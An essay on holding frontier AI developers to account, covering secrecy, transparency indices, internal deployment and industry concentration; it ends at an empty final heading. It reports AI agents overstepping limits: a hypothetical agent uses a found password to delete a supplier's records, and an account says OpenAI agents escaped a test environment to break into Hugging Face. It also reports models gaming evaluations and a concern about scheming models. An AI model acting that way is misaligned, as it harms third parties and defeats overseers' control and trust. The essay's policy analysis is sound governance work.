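# Holding the Builders of Large AI Systems to Account: Secrecy, Disclosure and the Risk of Leaks

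## What it means to hold an AI developer to account

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of the day. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People use these models to write software, draft contracts and look for medical advice. The developers' own staff use them too, often before outsiders know the models exist.

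Outsiders see only part of how a developer trains, tests and uses a large AI system, so it is unclear who can hold the developer to account. Some people think the main remedy is for developers to publish far more than they do. Others worry that publication would give dangerous or valuable knowledge to rivals, criminals and hostile states. This disagreement can't be resolved until it is clear what holding a developer to account would involve.

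### How developers make and release a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for good values for these weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text and other data through the network, and a program gradually adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights again, using examples and scored attempts at tasks, until the model follows instructions, declines certain requests and can work through long problems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped produce, that more and more of the improvement in models comes from post-training.

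Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. Developers also hold algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished methods for training or running better models. These are harder to protect than a file of weights, because many are short enough for an engineer to remember and take to another job.

Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and checks whether the safeguards hold. These tests have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so the tests can miss a dangerous ability. Meanwhile, the company may already be using the model internally. This is called internal deployment, and it can begin without any announcement. If the developer releases the model, it may sell access over the internet and keep the weights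 on its own computers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. A release usually comes with a system card, a document in which the developer describes the model, the tests it ran and the results. The developer chooses what to include in the card, within whatever the law requires.

Few organisations develop frontier AI systems. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, a document on how the company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. The count is only a rough guide to the number of frontier developers, since a company can publish a framework while its models trail the best, and a secret state programme would publish nothing. Still, it suggests a dozen or so firms, not hundreds. One reason is cost, as developers have announced data centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet at least 700 million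 people a week were already using the leading systems when the safety report came out in February 2026.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

"Accountability" is a popular word that few people define. *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability* (Bovens, 2006) cites a count by the scholar Melvin Dubnick, in which between 50 and 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress had the word in their titles. Most of those bills hardly used it elsewhere.

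Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough for a researcher to check whether it exists in a given case. His 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or even a journalist.

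The definition requires the actor to be under an obligation, which can be informal, so a company that explains itself only when it chooses to does not qualify. It also requires a particular forum, which rules out a press release addressed to the world. Some scholars contested the last element, the possibility of sanctions, because they thought reporting and debate were enough. Bovens disagreed, arguing that this possibility separates being held to account from merely handing over information. A forum that never fines anyone can still qualify if sanctions are possible, and it does not have to impose them itself. An audit office, for example, typically exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to penalize the minister.

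Accountability in this sense comes after the fact, which seems like a serious weakness for a technology whose worst accidents might be irreversible. It still offers some protection beforehand, because people who expect hard questions later tend to behave differently now.

Bovens's scheme can reasonably be applied to frontier developers, although he was writing about European public bodies and most of these developers are private companies. His longer paper already extends public accountability to private bodies that exercise public privileges or receive public money. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies his scheme to machine learning, where somebody has to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

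### Responsibility, liability and transparency

People confuse accountability with three related ideas, and a case from the 1980s helps to separate them. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes.

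Responsibility concerns whose doing an outcome was. Philosophers usually hold a person responsible only if they helped to cause the outcome, could have foreseen it and were free to act otherwise. In the Therac-25 case, many people partly met those conditions, but nobody met them fully.

Liability determines who pays for a harm, which the law can separate from blame. Under strict liability, a manufacturer compensates victims even if nobody proves it was at fault. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms with many contributors, because it shifts the loss from the victims to whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. But a company can pay compensation without explaining anything, whereas accountability requires someone to appear and answer questions.

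Transparency concerns what people can see, and it can exist without accountability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a public document. Its versions from 2023 to 2025 contained a pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. The February 2026 revision removed nearly all of that pledge, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), an opinion piece by a founding member of the Oversight Board that reviews content decisions at Meta. The company's chief scientist gave the reason that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anyone could compare the versions, but no outsider had the power to refuse the change. Bad publicity does count as a consequence under Bovens's definition, so this is not a pure case of transparency without accountability, but readers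 who might get angry are a weak substitute for a forum that can insist on an answer.

The reverse case, accountability that the public cannot watch, is an everyday matter in banking.

### A bank under a resident examiner

If managers at a US national bank with $600 billion in assets have been approving property loans on outdated valuations, the forum is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks. The OCC's page *Large and Global Financial Institutions* describes a continuous, on-site presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, so the OCC would already be at the bank when the trouble started.

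A bank examiner can find out more or less whatever she wants to about a bank. The U.S. Code's *Bank Examinations* (2010) gives her power to examine all the bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. The agency's handbook for examiners, OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), specifies prompt and unrestricted access to books and records, free communication with staff, and the same access to the records of outside firms that work for the bank. It also bars banks from using self-deleting chat applications in ways that keep records from examiners. She can therefore pull the loan files herself instead of relying on the managers' summary.

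If the examiner then judges the valuations to be bad, she can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that covers the deficient practice, its cause, what could happen if it continues and what the bank must do about it. The board of directors must oversee the repair. The examiner later checks whether the repair was made and whether it lasts, and labels the matter "past due" if not. A bank that thinks she is wrong can appeal to an ombudsman independent of the supervisors.

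If the bank stalls, the OCC can move to informal and then formal enforcement. It can fine the bank, its directors and other individuals, and in some cases remove insiders from the industry. Obstructing the examination can lead to criminal prosecution.

This arrangement meets every element of Bovens's definition of accountability, though the public sees very little of it. The examination report, including nearly all the ratings, is confidential, but the agency does publicise enforcement actions. Bovens would not call this *public* accountability, which needs open hearings and open judgements.

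Depositors have to trust an examiner whose work they cannot check, and an examiner who spends years in one bank may come to see things the bank's way. American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks* describes a long-standing perception that the resident programme leads to such capture.

The forum's power also depends on what it may treat as a fault, and that can change. Since November 2, 2026, a joint rule of the OCC and the federal deposit insurer has defined an "unsafe or unsound practice" as one that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and also has caused, or is likely to cause, material financial harm. This definition comes from *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The agency's announcement, OCC (2026), presents the rule as putting material financial risks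 ahead of shortcomings in policy, process and documentation. Whatever its merits for banks, a similar standard would severely limit oversight of AI, where faulty process and missing documentation may be all that an inspector can find before something goes wrong.

### A developer with an unreleased model

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer has trained a model but not released it. Engineers there run the model as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, to maintain the company's software. The agent finds a supplier's password in a log file, logs in to the supplier's system and deletes customer records. No government examiner works on the premises, so it is unclear who the forum is.

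The board of directors comes closest to being able to hold an AI developer to account, since it can demand any document and dismiss the chief executive. But in practice it relies on management for information, and outsiders cannot judge how closely it questions what it is told. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, for instance, but as Just Security points out, the committee's decisions are not public.

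The supplier knows that its records have vanished, but it may not know that an AI agent deleted them, or whose agent it was. The supplier would have to work out whom to sue before a court could order the developer to produce its logs and pay damages. Even then, the two companies might well settle in private.

A regulator knows what the developer has to report or chooses to report. How it can act on that information depends on the country. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make parts of it law.

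Customers can switch to another developer, though they have never used this model and have no reason to complain about it. Journalists and the public will hear of the incident if the developer or the supplier announces it, or if an employee talks.

A company can also create a forum for itself. Meta's Oversight Board issues binding rulings on individual posts, and it has overturned Meta's removal of an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities. Its wider recommendations are not binding, and Meta is its only source of money. An AI developer could copy this model, but a board that reviews posts starts with a post that everyone can see. An AI developer holds the logs, training records and weights itself, so any forum, unlike a bank examiner, depends on the developer for its facts.

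Even if a forum got the logs, it would still need a standard to judge them by. Bankers have long experience of what careful lending looks like, but there is much less experience of what careful practice looks like for an AI agent that may come across passwords. The developer might truthfully reply that the model passed every test the developer had, but current tests are too weak for that to settle much.

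### Four barriers from 1996

Some of these difficulties are older than modern AI. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerized society. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later revisited these barriers and found that they still exist.

The Therac-25 case illustrates the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. With the agent, one team chose the training data, another did the post-training, somebody else gave it access to the log files, and an engineer pressed the button. Machine learning involves even more people because developers build on other companies' models and toolkits, which also have many contributors. A workable solution is what Bovens calls corporate accountability, where the forum holds the organisation as a whole to account and leaves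 it to deal with its own staff. This suits frontier developers fairly well because there are few of them and each knows, or could find out, who did what.

Nissenbaum's second barrier to accountability was the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard. In 1996 this was often just an excuse. It is more plausible now, because a statistical system will make some errors however careful its developers are. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is right 94% of the time. Its developers can attribute any missed tumour to the expected 6%, and if performance drops well below the promised rate, they can blame a bug.

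Another way to avoid accountability is to blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a part but had no intentions. Saying "the agent did it" leaves out the people who gave the agent its access and let it run overnight, but it's an easy thing to say when the software writes fluent English and plans its own steps.

The last of the four barriers is ownership without liability. Software companies claimed strong property rights in their products while their licence terms disclaimed responsibility for the damage those products caused. Trade secrecy, the legal protection for valuable information that a business keeps confidential, makes this worse because a company can cite it to refuse access to independent auditors. This barrier is the most clearly a matter of choice, because legislatures and courts decide how much protection trade secrecy and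 disclaimers give.

All four assume that somebody has noticed a harm and is looking for someone to hold accountable. When an unreleased model causes the harm, that search may never start. The supplier restores its records from a backup, blames the loss on an ordinary intruder, and never questions the developer.

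## Why outsiders know so little about the most advanced models

Opacity means that outsiders, and sometimes the makers, cannot tell what went into a system or why it behaves as it does. The supplier that lost its customer records to an AI agent has this problem because it doesn't know whose agent got in. An engineer at the developer might have it too, if she has every log but still can't explain why the agent used a password it came across. The supplier needs someone to tell it whose agent it was, while the engineer needs an explanation that may not exist yet.

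### Secrecy, missing expertise and inscrutable models

Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), one of which is deliberate secrecy. Companies keep quiet to protect their lead over rivals or to stop people from gaming their systems, as spammers would if they knew exactly how a filter worked. Governments can also classify information.

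Outsiders' lack of expertise is another reason they know so little. Reading code is a specialist skill, so most legislators, judges and customers would learn little from the code even if a company shared it freely.

The remaining source of ignorance is the model itself. Burrell examined a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits well. A person explaining how to spot an 8 would probably mention two loops, but the network's weights did not correspond to loops, strokes or anything else a person would look for. A frontier model has billions of weights, and its makers can't read through them to find out why it gave a particular answer.

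These problems need different remedies. A law can force a secretive company to publish, or an inspector can examine the material in private. An audience that can't follow the material needs training or its own engineers instead. Publishing and teaching can't explain a model that its makers don't understand, but people can test how it behaves, study its internal workings, or use a simpler system where mistakes would have serious consequences. Testing is the most practical of these options, but it has become less reliable because, as Bengio and colleagues reported, models now recognise tests more often.

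Publishing code, which many people call for, therefore removes only the secrecy. Suppose the developer in the supplier's case posted all its training code online. The code describes how a program adjusts the weights, and probably no line of it mentions passwords. Most readers couldn't follow it. An expert could, but she still wouldn't know why the agent logged in, because that depends on the weights and the data that shaped them. She would learn more by running the agent many times in a similar setting and counting how often it did the same thing.

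Developers can also use the fact that nobody fully understands these models as cover for secrecy. But a developer knows which data it bought, how much computing power it used, what tests it ran and which employees can use an unreleased model. Much of what outsiders lack is ordinary information like this, which somebody at the company could look up.

### A hundred questions for 13 companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much of this ordinary information companies make public. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and they include the frontier models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money; 30 cover the model itself, including its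 tested abilities and risks; and 36 cover what happens after release. One indicator, for example, is whether a company discloses the five largest government contracts to use the model.

The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the team searched public documents itself with help from an AI agent. One company declined because it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another because it was too busy. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or update their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into responding to the index.

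| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report from mid-October, still treats the December 2025 edition as the latest.

Nobody can tell from the averages how much of the fall from 58 came from companies disclosing less, because the team rewrote the test in between and the group of companies changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged, and several became stricter. Under the old wording, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities only as "text generation", whereas it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The four companies new to the group all scored in the bottom half.

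Some companies clearly did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though it still finished in the top three of the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the index team's own summary, reports that Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report and that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

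IBM scored 95 for transparency, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in between. Wan and colleagues infer that companies mostly choose how transparent to be, since current conditions neither force them to disclose information nor prevent them from disclosing nearly all of it.

This inference is only partly convincing. IBM estimates that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million, and Writer, another high scorer that sells to businesses, puts its own cost at $7 million to $8 million. Frontier developers spend far more, so IBM and Writer are presumably giving away less valuable secrets. Wan and colleagues themselves observe that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. IBM's score shows that a company can answer almost every question and stay in business, but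 a frontier developer might lose more by doing the same.

### What the whole industry keeps quiet about

Stanford HAI says the entire industry is opaque about four subjects: training data, training compute (the computing power used to train a model), how people use the models, and the resulting impact on society.

Companies earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing basic properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. Only IBM names the sources of the data it licensed. Copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, give the others a good reason for silence. This secrecy also makes published test results harder to interpret, because a model may have been trained on the test questions and no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

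Only IBM and Writer reveal how much computing power the final training run used, but most companies name their compute provider, since doing so does them very little harm.

On the index, companies earned 25% of the points for usage data after release and 29% of those for impact. Some companies may lack this information, because those that give their weights away can't watch what people do with them. But a company can still earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it.

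The companies also disclose much more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues offer the obvious explanation that publicizing abilities helps sell the product, while admitting risks invites lawsuits.

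A high score doesn't mean that a company's disclosures are true. The scorers judged whether a company had answered clearly enough, and they had no access to its servers to check the answer, so a company that understated its energy use would get the same point as an honest one. The score also doesn't measure how useful the information is, since an organisation chart counts for as much as a risk evaluation. A company can earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids it to answer. The index is also little help in judging whether a model is safe, because a developer could describe a reckless test programme in full and score well.

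Partnership on AI, a non-profit, reviewed over 150 documents on 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but that outsiders still don't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, for instance, but the frequency of most other misuse remains unknown.

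Incident databases can't fill this gap. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports 362 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, up from 233 the year before. The increase could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that journalists paid more attention. To tell which, a researcher would need usage figures, which companies mostly withhold, and a way to count incidents the press never reported.

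Partnership on AI also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly move disclosure into private channels. Private disclosure can still produce accountability, as it does in banking, but the public cannot see it.

### Open weights are not open books

Publishing a model's weights removes some of the secrecy around it. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, test it without asking permission and study its internals, and the developer can't quietly replace the version they downloaded.

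But the weights don't come with an account of how the company made them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential companies that publish weights, all scored below the index average. Meta got 31, and the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. DeepSeek disclosed how long its final training run took and what hardware it used, but scored zero for usage, impact and monitoring after release.

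The five companies in the index that publish their weights average 50 points, against about 35 for the eight that keep theirs private. But IBM accounts for most of the difference, and the other four average 39. Knowing that a company publishes its weights is therefore very little help in predicting what else it discloses.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition of open-source AI that requires a data recipe. Mozilla checked 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included one. Fuller disclosure is possible, as a public consortium in Switzerland showed by releasing its national model with the weights, data and training code. The index excludes such developers because they are not companies.

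Even a complete release of this sort removes only secrecy. A model's billions of weights are just as hard to interpret once published, although many more people can try.

The best models usually cannot be downloaded. In Mozilla's 1 September 2026 snapshot of one capability ranking, the top four models were closed and the next four were open, with open models roughly four months behind.

### Models at work before any release

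The index covers only models that companies have released. The hardest case is internal deployment, which may come before a public release or replace it. A company could use its strongest models internally for months without a release that would prompt a system card, a news story or a score.

When a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it whether or not the company wants them to. Users complain, academics run experiments, journalists write about failures and competitors look for weaknesses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces no such evidence, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to reveal. A regulator could ask for more, but it has to know that a system exists before it can ask sensible questions about it.

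Companies have good commercial reasons to delay releasing their strongest models. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, that AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers. A model that can do their work helps the leading company build the next model sooner and pull further ahead. That company may decide to release less so that rivals gain less, and it might keep some models for internal use permanently.

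Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. A model might be scheming (covertly pursuing goals its makers did not intend) while it helps to build its successor. Or a company might gain so much economic and political power from its internal models that it threatens democratic institutions before anyone outside notices. They wrote that developers could be running these models with minimal scrutiny, but that there was no public evidence for or against this.

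Some evidence of internal use has appeared since, mostly from the companies themselves. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. OpenAI has described using its Codex model to monitor and debug the training run for later versions of Codex. Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test the behaviour of its Mythos Preview model before staff used it widely during the later stages of its development. It also published detailed test results for Mythos before releasing it. A developer can therefore report on an unreleased model, but in this case Anthropic decided when to do so and what to include.

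An internal model can also differ from the public version that outsiders have tested. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because the company has not trained them to refuse. Staff may let an internal model read private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. The company can also keep adjusting it, without providing the fixed versions that paying customers expect. This is a problem for any rule that relies on a single assessment, since a model assessed in March may have new data and permissions by May.

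Kwon and Casper found two further gaps in the American and European rules they studied. It was often unclear whether internal use counted as deployment, and regulators had few independent ways to find out what companies were doing. They also argue convincingly that this matters to people who will never use an internal model. Companies use unreleased models to help design the ones they sell later, so decisions outsiders cannot see affect what the public gets and how soon.

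### What developers could report about internal use

Calls for transparency often don't specify which questions companies should answer. Stix and colleagues proposed "targeted transparency", in which a company prepares a system card before it starts using a model internally and shares the card with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They suggested that governments could offer energy and better security in return, but they left much of the card's content open.

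Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list what developers should disclose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They first broaden the definition of internal deployment. Stix and colleagues, like Kwon and Casper, count a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work at the developer, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining core systems. This seems right, because an agent with access to a developer's log files is a concern because of what it can reach, and it matters little whether customers can rent the same model.

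Their questions fall into four categories, and they set out for each one why a developer might hesitate to answer.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Why a developer might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; what share of the computing power for running models goes to them | Reveals research strategy and may push rivals to speed up |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; whether they run for seconds, hours or days without a person steering | Reveals how the company works and may attract criticism |
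| Safety mitigations | What monitoring is in place; whether staff have tried to fool the monitors | Could show an attacker, or a misaligned model, where the weak points are |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits; roughly how many employees have access | Could expose poor internal processes |

If a company won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items. They say the company should describe the worrying behaviours it monitors for and how it would respond to them, how its internal models are more capable than its public ones, and what safeguards it has in place. It should also say what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how the review works. That share is particularly useful because outsiders could track it over time. If it fell from 80% to 10% in a year, they would have a specific change to ask about.

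They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. Reports published only with new releases would miss a model that keeps doing research between releases. The proposal is weak in letting the developer decide which changes are significant. They acknowledge that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush their reports.

The public would get a summary of each report, with sensitive passages removed, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details in confidence. This split is also Charnock and colleagues' main answer to the worry that disclosure could speed up a race. They accept that if a company revealed it had moved a large part of its computing power to internal AI research, its competitors might feel they had to follow. They would therefore have the company publish only broad or normalised figures, and give anything more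 revealing to evaluators under non-disclosure agreements or to regulators in private reports.

That answer works reasonably well against leaks to rivals, provided the confidential channel is secure. Its drawback is that the public would see only an imprecise figure for the share of computing power that goes to internal research, which is one of the better clues to how fast AI is taking over its own development. That share isn't among the four priority items either. Charnock and colleagues also argue that the risk of a race is minimal because regulators would gain a better view of safety practices. This is less persuasive, because a regulator's better view wouldn't reassure a rival who has read the public summary.

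Disclosure could also discourage managers from investigating thoroughly, since they would have to publish what they find. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings confidential to reduce this effect, but this would again leave the information with a small group instead of the public.

The most serious limitation is that outsiders can't easily check any of these reports. A developer could understate what its internal models can do, and nobody without access to the models and the systems around them could object. As an example of checking that would help, Charnock and colleagues cite METR, an evaluator that four developers allowed to test their most capable internal models in 2026. They also think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report can be held against them later. But that deterrent depends on somebody learning the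 truth from another source, such as an employee who talks or an inspector with independent access to the logs.

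## How concentration weakens accountability

Few people outside the frontier developers could tell whether a company's account of its internal models was wrong, partly because of secrecy and partly because so few organisations do this kind of work.

Concentration means that a few organisations hold most of what it takes to build frontier AI: computing power, skilled staff, money and practical knowledge of how to train a large model. Concentration and secrecy can each exist without the other, though people often confuse them. One international laboratory could build all the world's frontier models and publish everything it did. Conversely, there are a great many quantitative trading firms, and hardly any will tell outsiders how their models work.

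The argument that concentration weakens accountability begins with the cost of frontier models, which is so high that few organisations can build them. Most people with the skill to judge such a model therefore work for one of these organisations, or depend on one for access, money or their next job. A regulator, court or legislature then has to get its evidence from the company it is judging. It asks weaker questions and imposes weaker penalties, because it can't prove much and may not want to damage a company the country relies on.

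### Who can afford a frontier model

Developing a leading model now costs billions of dollars. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on the state of AI in the second quarter of 2026, only five companies have been able to spend that much, and three of them have had little success.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five American firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computers they rent abroad. The five American firms are still buying, and their capital spending was $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year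 earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

But a company that owns computers might not use them for frontier models. Google and Meta need many of theirs for cloud customers, advertising and recommendations, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computers they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

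| Developer | Middle estimate (millions of H100s) | 90% range (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a rough estimate of 16 million running worldwide, so these five developers probably used well under half. They haven't cornered the supply, but they might. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% and grew a third faster than the world total, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes the recent pace of growth continues.

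Open-weight models are better evidence against the claim that only a few organisations can build at this level. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also gives the lag of about four months that Mozilla reported. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, reached frontier-level performance in July. In a post for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei attributes much of China's progress to distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, which costs far less than starting from scratch. If he is right, the developers who are catching up still need a leading model to copy.

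Only a few companies can be the first to reach a new level of AI capability, but more can reach it a few months later. Those months matter a great deal for accountability, because a developer may be using its best model internally while nobody outside has a comparable model to check it with.

Rivals also depend on each other. Epoch AI's article on the frontier labs reports that Anthropic agreed to rent a data centre from xAI, now part of SpaceX, for up to $15 billion a year, and Google supplies Anthropic with chips while competing with it. Competitors would normally be quick to point out each other's bad practices, but they may be slower to do so when the competitor is also a customer.

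### Who can judge one

In 2023 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* that the necessary expertise was still concentrated in a handful of companies. They wanted the US government to build its own models. One advantage of doing so is that the government would employ engineers who could judge models built by others.

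When senior safety staff leave one developer, they often join or found another. Former OpenAI safety staff started Anthropic. According to Obsolete's 2025 report *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved in February 2025 to Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, who had led safety at OpenAI, joined the same start-up. These examples cover only a few prominent people from one company, so they don't show where most researchers go.

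Money can also keep people loyal after they leave. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. OpenAI soon dropped its terms restricting criticism, following press reports about them. But anyone who still holds shares in a former employer has a financial reason to hope it stays out of trouble.

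Still, some outsiders have the skill to investigate AI companies. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, the non-profit evaluator, investigated and published a detailed report in late August. But METR had no right of access. OpenAI brought it in and could have chosen not to. The argument that concentration weakens accountability is therefore stronger when it rests on outsiders' lack of access than on their lack of talent.

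### Where the evidence comes from

Even the figures for computing power depend partly on what the companies disclose. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its capacity over time in electrical power, so Epoch AI can say more about its growth than about any other developer's. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million chips because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its computers between DeepMind and the rest of its business.

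Regulators can sometimes demand the information they need. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI for information about safety incidents and privacy policies, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). A subpoena is much stronger than a request, but the company's own staff still search the files and assemble the answer.

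Victims can also provide evidence. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's servers, so OpenAI did not control all the evidence in the Hugging Face case. A forum therefore doesn't have to rely solely on the developer to investigate harms that reach other people's computers. It depends on the developer much more for what happens inside the company, such as an agent quietly altering the training of the next model.

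### Money, votes and penalties

Lobbying is the usual evidence that large companies weaken the bodies meant to judge them. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. In the third quarter, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record for lobbying spending. Their filings add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog Project On Government Oversight put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

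These sums are modest. The five big owners of AI computers spend as much on capital every three or four minutes, and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* notes that Google alone regularly spends over $3 million a quarter on lobbying. The subjects of the lobbying are more telling than the amounts. OpenAI lobbied on how the government should oversee AI safety and on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors, so it was helping to shape the forum that would judge it.

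AI companies and their investors also clearly disagree about regulation, and their political money supports both stricter and lighter rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all of it was on the side of no regulation and no accountability, but that was hard to maintain after the November 2026 elections. Public First, which Anthropic and Amodei partly fund and which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million and won 41 of 48 races, though many of those were safe seats. It is still uncomfortable that a developer helps pay to elect its own regulators, even strict ones.

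The argument that concentration weakens accountability has the most support on penalties. On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves, with internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. President Trump called the pact morally binding, which implies that nobody can enforce it.

Shareholders can usually hold a company to account by voting out its board. *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote* (Linford, 2026), a newsletter that relies on the news site Semafor for this, reports that Anthropic's plan for its stock market listing gave its seven co-founders 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote through a single share. New investors could sell their shares in protest but couldn't outvote the founders.

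### What a concentrated builder could hide

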